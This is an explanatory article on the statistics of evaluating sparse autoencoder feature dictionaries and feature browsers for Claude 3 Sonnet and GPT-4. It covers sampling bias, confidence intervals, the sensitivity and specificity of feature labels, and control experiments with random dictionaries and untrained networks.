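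**The dictionary misses much of what GPT-4 does.** Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at the chosen layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. With this replacement, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

The usual way of reporting the same result would have sounded much better. Earlier researchers compared the loss with what happens when they set all the activations at that layer to zero:

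$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2% on this measure, but zeroing a whole layer damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. If, to use invented numbers, the original loss is 2.0 and the loss with zeroed activations is 12.0, a fidelity of 98.2% corresponds to a loss of 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is tiny next to 10, but language models improve slowly with more compute, so a gap of that size can separate a model from one trained with a tenth as much. Gao and colleagues deserve credit for putting the 10% figure in the main text and the 98.2% in a footnote.

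The 10% figure refers to training compute, so it doesn't mean that the dictionary captures a tenth of GPT-4's abilities. It also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure of at least 65% of the variance, which measures how close the reconstructed numbers are to the originals, not how well the model works with them. Readers couldn't reproduce the 10% figure because they would have needed GPT-4's weights, the full autoencoder and a set of models trained with less compute, and OpenAI released none of these. As with Sonnet, the feature pages couldn't show what the autoencoder had missed. OpenAI suggests that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or even trillions of features.

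## What a partial sample can and cannot establish

Readers could open about 0.4% of the GPT-4 dictionary, and apparently a much smaller share of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Each page showed only a tiny part of the text that activates its feature. What readers can infer from either sample depends much more on how the publisher chose it than on its size. A random sample of 100 features would support a decent estimate for a dictionary of millions, while 65,536 features chosen for quality might reveal almost nothing about the rest. However the publisher picks the examples, readers can't learn how often a feature misses its concept from a page that shows only text that activates the feature.

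### Hand-picked features

If a publisher picks *k* features to show and a reader agrees that every one is interpretable, the reader knows that the dictionary has at least *k* interpretable features. The rest could all be interpretable or all be meaningless. Anthropic's safety appendix lists 68 features from a dictionary with about 12 million live ones. If all 68 descriptions are right, between 0.0006% and 100% of the live features are interpretable. A selected sample can still establish that interpretable features exist, which is all that Templeton and colleagues set out to do with their four showcase features.

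Milder selection can do a surprising amount of damage too. Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, give an exact formula for the error in a sample's average:

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the sample's average minus the whole population's. On the right, *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation, or how much values vary across the population. The important term is ρ, the correlation between being in the sample and having a high value, which is zero on average in a random sample.

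In survey data covering 2.3 million potential voters in the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between voting for Trump and being in the data was about −0.005. Even this small correlation made the data no better for estimating Trump's vote share than a random sample of about 400 people who all answered truthfully.

The same calculation works for GPT-4's features. Suppose we score each feature 1 if it is interpretable and 0 if it isn't, and assume for illustration that half of the dictionary is interpretable. If OpenAI's "16 million" means 2²⁴, or 16.8 million, the browser had one feature in 256, so the square root is about 16. With a correlation of 0.005 between being interpretable and being in the browser, 54% of the browser's features would be interpretable instead of 50%. This would happen if interpretable features were about 17% more likely than the others to be included.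 Checking all 65,536 pages would then estimate the interpretable share of the dictionary no more accurately than checking 157 features drawn from it at random.

If OpenAI had included only interpretable features in its browser, the correlation between inclusion and interpretability would still be just 0.06, yet the whole browser would be no better than one randomly chosen feature for estimating what share of all features are interpretable.

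Chance alone produces much smaller correlations. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of survey methods, notes that in a random sample ρ is on the order of one over the square root of the population size. For this dictionary, that is about 0.0002. Readers can't calculate ρ for a feature browser because it depends on the features they can't see.

### Random features

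With a random sample, a reader can estimate the share of interpretable features and work out how far off the estimate might be. If 60 of 100 random features look interpretable, the usual 95% interval is

$$0.6 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} = 0.6 \pm 0.096$$

or about 50% to 70%. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, prefers a slightly longer formula, the Wilson method, which gives 50% to 69%. The choice matters more for small counts. If only 1 of 20 features looks interpretable, the usual formula gives a lower limit of −5%, which is impossible, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 1% to 24%.

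| Random pages opened | Interpretable | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 57% to 63% |

As long as a random sample is a small part of the dictionary, the dictionary's size has almost no effect on the precision of the estimate, so 100 random features are as informative about 16 million features as about 16,000. With a truly random button, a reader could therefore have made a useful estimate for GPT-4 in an afternoon.

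The interval accounts only for chance variation in which pages were drawn. It doesn't cover disagreements about what counts as interpretable, and a stricter reader might accept 40 of the same 100 pages. It also applies only to the set of features the button drew from, so if the button skipped dead features, the estimate is for live ones.

A random sample of features also doesn't establish what share of activations people can interpret, because it counts every feature once and some features are active far more often than others. If the confusing 40% were the features active most often, most of the activations on an ordinary page of text could belong to features that nobody understands.

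### Kinds of feature that don't turn up

Readers might also want to know what a dictionary lacks. If someone checked all 65,536 GPT-4 pages for features about forging signatures and found none, how many such features could the full dictionary still contain?

Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a single death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for such cases, often called the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

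For the GPT-4 browser, assuming that its features were a random sample, the limit is

$$\frac{3}{65{,}536} \times 16{,}777{,}216 = 768$$

So the dictionary could still have about 770 features of the kind the reader didn't find. If it had 100, the browser would include none of them about two times in three.

Few people would open all 65,536 pages. If a reader opens 100 random pages and finds no feature of a given kind, the rule implies that the dictionary could still contain up to about 500,000 of them. If the 1,000 random features reported for Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary were all live and none were of that kind, that dictionary could still contain up to 36,000.

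A single clear example is enough to show that a kind of feature exists, so a browser is much better for confirming that the dictionary has a feature than for ruling one out. If the publisher hand-picked the features, the rule of three doesn't apply, and a failed search shows only that the publisher left the feature off the list.

### Blocks of index numbers

OpenAI may have released the first 65,536 features in its list, which would be a simple but non-random choice. Such a block is as good as a random sample if the features are exchangeable. Craiu and colleagues define random quantities as exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same however one rearranges their labels. For a dictionary, this means that knowing a feature's number does not help predict its quality, its subject or how often it is active.

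This is plausible for GPT-4 unless OpenAI sorted the list after training. For instance, if it had put the most frequently active features first, the block might be full of features for punctuation and common words, and a reader would underestimate how many of the features outside it concern narrow subjects.

A reader could try to detect sorting by comparing pages from the beginning and end of the block. This would catch an abrupt change, but probably not a gradual one. If the share of interpretable features fell steadily from 100% at the start of the full list to 0% at the end, it would drop by only 0.4 percentage points across the first 65,536 features. Nearly every feature in the block would be interpretable, and the reader would conclude that the same was true of the whole dictionary, when only half of it was interpretable.

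Only the publisher can really settle this, and one sentence about how it numbered the features would be enough.

### Three ways to choose examples

Even if the features are a random sample, the examples on their pages may not be. Consider an invented feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that is active on one million tokens of some text collection. Its activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one tenth of the maximum, cut off at the maximum. In other words, weak activations are common and strong ones rare, and each step up of a tenth of the maximum makes them about 2.7 times rarer. The share of activations above a given fraction *x* of the maximum is then very nearly

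$$e^{-10x}$$

About 63% of the activations fall in the lowest tenth of the range and under 1% in the upper half.

Suppose also that strong activations are always about the bridge and weak ones often aren't, as Anthropic found for its real bridge feature. A page with ten examples from each of ten equal-width buckets might look like this, with all the numbers invented or calculated from the invented distribution:

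| Strength (% of maximum) | Share of all activations | Examples on the page | About the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 63.2% | 10 | 3 |
| 10–20 | 23.3% | 10 | 6 |
| 20–30 | 8.6% | 10 | 8 |
| 30–40 | 3.1% | 10 | 9 |
| 40–100 | 1.8% | 60 | 60 |

Of the 100 examples on this page, 86 are about the bridge. The upper half of the range takes up half of the page but contains only 0.7% of the activations.

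A page of the 20 top-activating examples would be entirely about the bridge. All 20 would be above 96% of the maximum, and together they would make up 0.002% of the activations. They would show that the feature can respond to the bridge but very little about the other 999,980 activations, so they have the same limits as hand-picked features.

In a frequency-weighted sample of 100, only about 44 examples would be about the bridge, which is the feature's overall specificity. All three pages would show real examples of the same feature, but a reader who assumed the page they saw was representative would estimate the feature's specificity at 100%, 86% or 44%.

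### Reweighting a bucketed page

The bucketed page contains nearly everything a reader needs to get from 86% to 44%. Only the second column of the table is missing from a real page. With it, the reader could multiply the fraction of bridge examples in each bucket by that bucket's share of the activations and add up the results:

$$(0.632 \times 0.3) + (0.233 \times 0.6) + (0.086 \times 0.8) + (0.031 \times 0.9) + (0.018 \times 1) \approx 0.44$$

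This works because an example's chance of appearing on the page depends only on its strength, which the reader can see. More generally, Craiu and colleagues explain that an analyst with missing data can avoid selection bias by including the chance of recording each value in the calculation, as long as that chance depends only on what the analyst observes.

Without the shares, the reader knows only that the overall figure is between the worst bucket's 30% and the best bucket's 100%, a range too wide to be much use. Templeton and colleagues plot how often each activation strength occurs for their four showcase features, so a reader could estimate rough shares from those charts. But the charts describe the autoencoder's training data, and the examples in the browser came from other texts.

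Reweighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty, because the lowest bucket accounts for 63% of the activations and the page has only ten examples from it. The margin of error on the 44% estimate is roughly 19 percentage points either way, about the same as for a frequency-weighted sample of 25. A publisher could reduce this error with little extra work by showing more examples from the weakest buckets.

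### The case for equal-width buckets

Anthropic's equal-width buckets avoid a serious weakness of frequency-weighted samples, which rarely include strong activations. For the invented feature, a sample of 100 would have a 51% chance of containing nothing from the upper half of the range, and a reader would need a sample of nearly 130,000 to expect ten examples from the top tenth. With only 100 examples, the reader would probably guess that the feature had something to do with the bridge, but wouldn't learn that its strongest activations are always about the bridge.

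Equal spacing is also an older idea in interpretability. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues looked for directions in an image-recognition network's activations that corresponded to one changing property, such as the angle of an edge. They generated images for a series of points along each direction, and points spaced evenly between the lowest and highest observed values gave the most informative images. Viewing the images in order lets a person see how the property changes, which is what someone naming a feature needs. They also warn of confirmation bias, because people more readily notice changes they expect.

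Another argument for giving strong activations extra weight is that they matter more to the model. Doubling a feature's activation doubles its contribution to the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues write that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, and find it encouraging that these are also the most specific. An evaluation score in an August 2024 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread follows this reasoning by weighting each example by its activation as a fraction of the feature's maximum.

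I think this is a reasonable view, but it doesn't justify reading specificity straight off a bucketed page.

Weighting the invented feature's examples by strength gives a specificity of about 63%, above 44% but well below 86%. Even with this weighting, the upper half of the range accounts for only 4% of the feature's total activation. A publisher who wants to show the full range can keep the buckets and print each one's share beside it.

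### What active examples leave out

Sensitivity is a harder problem that better sampling of active examples doesn't solve. Templeton and colleagues mention that rounding weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. If Anthropic did this to the lowest tenth of the invented feature's range, its specificity would rise from 44% to 69%, but the feature would also stop responding to 43% of the bridge mentions that had activated it. The page would show only the improvement, because the missed mentions could no longer appear there.

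The two quantities are connected by a simple formula:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{specificity} \times \frac{\text{share of tokens where the feature is active}}{\text{share of tokens where the concept is present}}$$

A perfect frequency-weighted sample provides only the specificity. The invented feature, before any rounding, is active on about 444,000 tokens that concern the bridge. Its sensitivity is 89% if the collection has 500,000 such tokens, but 9% if it has 5 million. The feature's page could be identical in both cases.

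Examples where a feature is active can't show that its label is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a "don't stop" feature whose active examples all fit the label "stop" as well. To see that "stop" is too broad, a reader needs examples where the word appears but the feature is inactive, such as "bus stop".

A reader may occasionally notice a miss within a snippet, such as when a passage names the bridge twice but the feature activates only once. Passages that name the bridge without activating the feature at all never appear.

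Both companies drew their examples from public text collections, so a reader can search the Pile for passages about the bridge, but can't tell whether the feature was active on them without running the model. A page with 120 examples leaves out 999,880 of the invented feature's million activations, so a passage's absence from the page is very weak evidence that the feature was inactive on it.

The reader has no record of activations on those texts. For a concept that a program can count, even one summary number would help. For example, the Arabic feature from Anthropic's one-layer model had a specificity of 81% in data where 0.13% of tokens were Arabic script. If its page also listed the share of tokens on which the feature was active, say 0.12% (an invented figure), the reader could calculate its sensitivity as 0.81 × 0.12 / 0.13, or about 75%. This wouldn't work for a concept like deception,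 because no text search can find every instance.

Researchers with access to a model can test sensitivity directly. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did this for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with public weights, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 activating snippets, ten of them from among the strongest, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. They then ran the new texts through Gemma and counted how many activated the feature. The method doesn't use a label, so a bad label can't distort the result.

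Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 50% or less, and 23 had 20% or less. Sensitivity was measured on only ten texts per feature, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 80%, about 44 would score 50% or less, but fewer than one would score 20% or less. Most of the 23 therefore do fail to activate on texts much like the ones that activate them.

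The new texts seem to have been fair tests. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the 62 texts that failed to activate the target feature as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

Tian and colleagues also describe a known cause of such misses, called feature absorption. A dictionary may have a general feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra. Because training rewards using few features at once, the general feature can fail to activate on algebra, where only the narrower one activates. A page for the mathematics feature would show many examples of mathematics, and few readers would notice that algebra was missing.

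Most of the features the researchers tested were sensitive, but the study covered only fairly common ones. It left out features with fewer than 15 activating snippets in 2 million tokens, and features that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. These rules excluded 79% of the features in the dictionaries with a million features.

Average sensitivity was 92% to 94% in dictionaries with 65,000 features, but only 85% to 87% in those with a million. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is about 32 times the size of the million-feature dictionaries, and the GPT-4 dictionary is 16 times their size. If the trend continues at that scale, the Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 features may be considerably less sensitive, but only Anthropic and OpenAI can test this.

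## Experiments on how far top-activating examples mislead

Researchers have used models they can inspect to test whether the pattern shared by a feature's strongest examples shows what the feature represents. They mostly compared features with random controls, which often produced equally coherent examples. In one model, annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. In later experiments, labels for dictionaries with largely random directions, and for networks with random weights, scored nearly as well as labels for trained ones. Many of the labels described the examples correctly, but they did not establish that the model had learned the concept or that the feature would respond to it elsewhere.

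### One neuron in several collections of text

In an early experiment, described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons rather than autoencoder features. BERT is a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from online novels. For each neuron in the final layer, they looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

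Neuron 221's top examples suggested a clear label in each of three datasets, but no single label fit all three. On the Quora questions, the neuron seemed to be about songs, since its top examples asked what songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash mean. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top examples began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. In the novels, they described a character taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket.

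To find out how common this was, two annotators recorded any pattern they saw in each set of ten sentences. Some sets were the top examples for a neuron or for a random direction, which is a combination of neurons with random weights. The other sets were sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
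|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

With so few sets, 80% and 82% are effectively the same. The patterns were also about equally strong. On average, 6.8 of the ten sentences fit the pattern for neurons and 6.9 did for random directions. A coherent set of top examples for a neuron was therefore no evidence that BERT used that neuron for anything in particular.

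The last row of the table counts each annotator's judgment separately, so it is the relevant one for anyone who reads a feature page alone. Annotators found a pattern in random sentences 19 times out of 58, about a third of the time. They also differed a lot, with one recording 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the illusion to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster and share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions, which a simple classifier could tell apart accurately, so changing the collection changes which cluster lies furthest along a given direction. Unusual sentences add to the illusion. The most atypical 1% of the Quora questions supplied 48% of the top examples,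 and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers.

Some of BERT's directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, since a random pair has a 1.7% probability of showing a trend in even one collection. A reader can't tell from the top examples in a single collection which trends will hold in the others.

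### Why the choice of text matters for a browser

The Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 browsers both used public text instead of the companies' own training data or chats, so their readers were like someone who had seen neuron 221's top-activating examples only from Quora. A label based on examples from public text describes what the feature responds to in that text.

Autoencoder features might be more stable than BERT's neurons, but how often they activate also depends on the text. Paulo and colleagues examined a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. On 10 million tokens of web text from the RedPajama collection, split into pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never activated and about 30% activated no more than 200 times. The share that never activated fell from 15% to 1% when the researchers switched to a version of the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's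 training data, and from 15% to 5% when they used pieces of 1,024 tokens, as in training.

In a smaller dictionary for the same model, with 16,000 features, about 10% of features were rarely active on the web text, compared with 30% in the larger one. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary learned more features specific to its training data. The dictionaries for GPT-4 and Sonnet are more than a hundred times larger than that one. If the trend continues, many of their features may respond mainly to text that the browsers didn't include, and the pages for these features would show only the closest matches available. A browser could guard against this by showing top examples from two or three text collections separately, so readers could see whether the pattern holds.

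### Dictionaries with random parts

The BERT result doesn't automatically apply to sparse autoencoders. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar control on dictionaries for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers compared fully trained dictionaries with three kinds that were partly random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions are random and never change, and training adjusts everything else.
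- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and can move, but their cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights are random and never change, so training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The label test used 200 random features from each dictionary. GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 top-activating texts, then used the label to guess which of 100 new texts activated the feature. Half of the new texts activated it, at various strengths, and the other half were random texts that did not.

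They also tested how well a single feature could classify texts, for instance by language or sentiment, and how precisely they could edit facts. After a successful edit, Gemma's outputs would place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The results below are for one type of autoencoder in the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Fully trained | Best partly random dictionary | Type |
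|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87–0.88 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Classification with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Precise editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |

These gaps are small, but the comparison uses the best random dictionary for each measure, and no single random dictionary matches the trained one on every measure. For example, the frozen decoder that scored 0.69 on classification scored only 0.55 on editing.

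Korznikov and colleagues also found some clear advantages for the fully trained dictionaries. They made 30 comparisons on each of three measures, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for classification and in 20 for editing. In a later layer of Gemma, one type of trained dictionary scored 0.81 on classification, while its best random counterpart scored 0.74.

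The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for browser users, because the encoder determines which texts appear on a feature's page. Only about 30% of its features had labels that scored above 0.7. Most features with random activation patterns therefore didn't get good labels, which is fairly reassuring.

The soft-frozen dictionary did much better, but its encoder was free to learn, and its decoder was also freer than the term "near random" implies. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, including a real feature's. The researchers calculate that a soft-frozen direction has virtually no chance of matching a given real feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough to score well. Raising the minimum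 similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves much less room for a match, but it reduced the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

Korznikov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth type, which keeps only the *k* largest activations, as GPT-4's autoencoder does, recovered 43%. However, it had no such advantage on Gemma's real activations, where its partly random versions again performed nearly as well as the fully trained one.

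The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right, because a label accuracy of 0.90 is much less impressive when a dictionary that can't have found the model's exact directions scores 0.88.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A stricter control is to randomise the language model itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random weights, which can't do anything useful with language.

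Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each dictionary. It was then given new texts with some words highlighted, and judged from the label whether the highlighting was correct. The paper reports the scores as curves, and for the largest model, the curves for the normal and random versions overlap. To confirm that the test could detect meaningless features, the researchers also fed the normal model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

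A random network can produce features that can be labeled because it still turns each word into a distinctive pattern of numbers, and any given word is rare in ordinary text. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "dog" even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues think random layers either preserve or strengthen this structure in the text. Their small-scale simulations support both explanations, but they do not determine which matters more.

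The label "dog" would be accurate for such a feature and its page would look convincing, but the page wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned the concept in training.

Trained models did produce a different kind of feature. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that is active only on "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers in the trained models but stayed low in the random copies, because most features there kept responding to one or a few tokens.

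Readers can do a rough version of this test by counting how many different words are highlighted on a page. OpenAI's feature for things being flawed does well because its snippets share hardly any vocabulary. If the same word is highlighted in every snippet, a random network could have produced the page.

Other comparisons also favour trained models. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, label scores were clearly higher for the trained version than for the random one, and Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in the smaller Pythia models. They also cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is a harder test because useful concepts such as a knight fork, unlike words, don't necessarily appear sparsely in the input. They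 conclude that a high average label score doesn't show that autoencoders have succeeded on trained language models, but they don't conclude that autoencoders fail on them.

### Labels that are too broad

The "don't stop" example illustrates a further weakness of all these label scores. It comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to label the neurons of a smaller model. Leo Gao, later the first author of the GPT-4 autoencoder paper, found the neuron and noticed that GPT-4's labels tended to be too broad.

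The project had GPT-4 predict, from the label alone, how active the neuron would be on each token, and scored the label by the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Paulo and colleagues explain that researchers usually calculate this score on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, meaning that the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". The neuron may still behave differently on other texts that fit the label.

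In an invented example, a collection contains 10,000 uses of "stop", and a feature is active on 1,000 of them, all after "don't", "can't" or "won't". With the label "stop", the feature has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of only 10%. A test with 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones would probably not reveal that the label is too broad. If each text has 32 tokens and "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the chance that at least one inactive text contains the word is only about 15%.

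| Test texts | Correct with the label "stop" | Correct with the label "stop after a negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 active, 50 random inactive | Usually 100 | 100 |
| 50 active, 50 inactive but containing "stop" | 50 | 100 |

In the second test, the broad label does no better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues also used 50 random inactive texts in their test, so their scores of 0.90 and 0.88 are weak evidence about whether the labels were too broad. A harder test might or might not have separated the two dictionaries more clearly.

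*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, an independent audit of the GPT-4 labels, took the stricter approach of treating each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the effect the labels implied.

A label can also be too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' software, gives the example of a label that mentions "stop" only after "don't", which leaves out "won't stop". In its tests on GPT-2, published in July 2024, labels written only from top-activating texts didn't cover a feature's weaker uses, so they did worse than labels written from a sample of all the texts that activate the feature.

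EleutherAI also reversed the test by asking a language model to write sentences that fit a label, then checking whether those sentences activated the feature. For a significant fraction of the 300 labels it tried, the sentences didn't activate the feature. Some labels may have left out essential context, or the model may have written poor sentences.

### Testing labels against similar texts

Researchers can check whether a label is too broad by testing it on texts that seem to fit the label but don't activate the feature. Writing such texts by hand for thousands of features is impractical, so EleutherAI proposed taking them from the examples of features with similar directions. For example, if one feature activates on "don't stop" and a similar one on "bus stop", the second feature's examples are good tests of the first feature's label.

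Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method in a fuller test of dictionaries for eight open models. It worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote each label from up to ten top-activating examples, plus five from each quartile of the feature's activations.
2. A different language model used the label to judge new texts, including up to 50 active ones drawn from across the quartiles.
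3. It had to tell these apart from 50 random inactive texts, and then from up to 50 inactive texts on which a similar feature was active.

Each quartile contains a quarter of all the activations, so taking an equal number of examples from each samples activations roughly in proportion to how often they occur, which Anthropic's equal-width buckets don't do. The texts used to write the labels came from different articles than the texts used to test them, so a label couldn't score well just by describing the examples it was based on.

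The score is the probability that the judging model rates an active text above an inactive one, so guessing would give 0.5. These are the results for randomly chosen features in ordinary dictionaries, with one of Alibaba's Qwen models writing the labels and one of Mistral's judging them:

| Model | Random inactive texts | Inactive texts from similar features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
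| Pythia 160M | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The harder texts lowered every model's score, removing between 30% and 47% of its margin over guessing. When the two language models swapped roles, all the scores fell again, though by less. The labels were still clearly better than guesses, so they capture something real about the features. But a score based on random inactive texts makes them look considerably more precise than they are.

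A lower score doesn't always mean that the label is badly written; the problem may be in the feature. Feature absorption, for instance, could make a text about algebra count against the label "mathematics" even if that label is the best available. A reader who relied on the label would still be wrong about that text.

Delisle and Tan also tested the 100 features in each dictionary whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. In five of the eight models, these features were much harder to label than typical ones. Their labels scored only 0.47 to 0.57 even against random inactive texts, which made them almost useless, and 0.59 to 0.67 with the roles swapped. The researchers attribute this to many of these features combining to reconstruct a few extremely large activations, without having a clear meaning of their own.

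### Applying the results to Sonnet and GPT-4

The largest model in any of these experiments has 9 billion parameters, and the largest dictionary has about 262,000 features, so the percentages can't be used as error rates for Sonnet or GPT-4. The BERT figures apply even less, because they concern neurons and whole sentences.

The warning about the choice of text carries over best to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, because it doesn't depend on a model's size. The only evidence here on dictionary size suggests that larger dictionaries are more sensitive to that choice.

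The results for random networks are harder to extrapolate to larger models. In Pythia, the gap in label scores narrowed as the models grew, so high scores for a much larger model wouldn't prove that its features came from training. But trained features also became more abstract in later layers, and the GPT-4 dictionary comes from five-sixths of the way through the network. Anthropic's finding that features are easier to explain than neurons doesn't show whether Sonnet's features came from training, because it didn't include a comparison with a randomized copy of Sonnet.

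Some individual features behave in ways that a random network's features almost certainly would not. Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on the bridge's name in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and nothing would lead a network with random weights to represent those names alike. The feature for errors in code responded to a misspelled variable but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Both results are good evidence that the features reflect something learned, but Anthropic chose these examples, so they are little guide to the typical feature.

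The confusing effect of very large activations may be smaller for GPT-4. Delisle and Tan found little of the underlying distortion in OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries when they measured it on activation vectors rescaled by OpenAI's method, and Gao and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's activations the same way.

Overly broad labels remain a problem for both browsers, because a feature's page has no texts on which the feature is inactive. Anthropic's map of related features can lead a reader to suitable test texts, but it doesn't show whether the original feature is active on them. For example, a reader could go from the Golden Gate Bridge feature to a neighbouring one and find passages about other landmarks, which would be a hard test of the bridge label. But the colours on that page show only where the neighbouring feature is active.

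## What outside readers tried to check

Within days of Anthropic's release, readers began checking its claims in blog posts and their comments. They found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge, and they raised several other suspicions that only Anthropic could settle. For GPT-4, the main documented finding is a single puzzling feature. Most checks stopped when readers needed to run the model or search the whole dictionary. The one exception was Golden Gate Claude, a modified version of Sonnet that Anthropic opened to the public for a day. It let anyone test one feature's effect with their own prompts.

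### The bridge feature at ordinary strength

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Robert_AIZI, uses a chart from Anthropic's paper to check the bridge feature's label. The chart shows how often the feature is active at each strength and how Claude 3 Opus scored the text there on its four-step scale. Reading the chart by eye, Robert_AIZI concluded that the median activation scores 0, meaning the text is irrelevant to the bridge. He concluded that the label fits only at very high strengths, which he estimated make up less than 10% of the feature's activations.

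This matters less to someone who wants to push the model towards a concept, because they can set the feature to a very high value, where its meaning is clear. But someone who wants to shut the model down whenever the feature for errors in code is active would get too many false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but would also miss some real errors.

The chart was enough for this feature, but Anthropic published such charts only for its four showcase features. For the others, readers had only the browser, so Robert_AIZI asked Anthropic to add each bucket's share of the activations to it.

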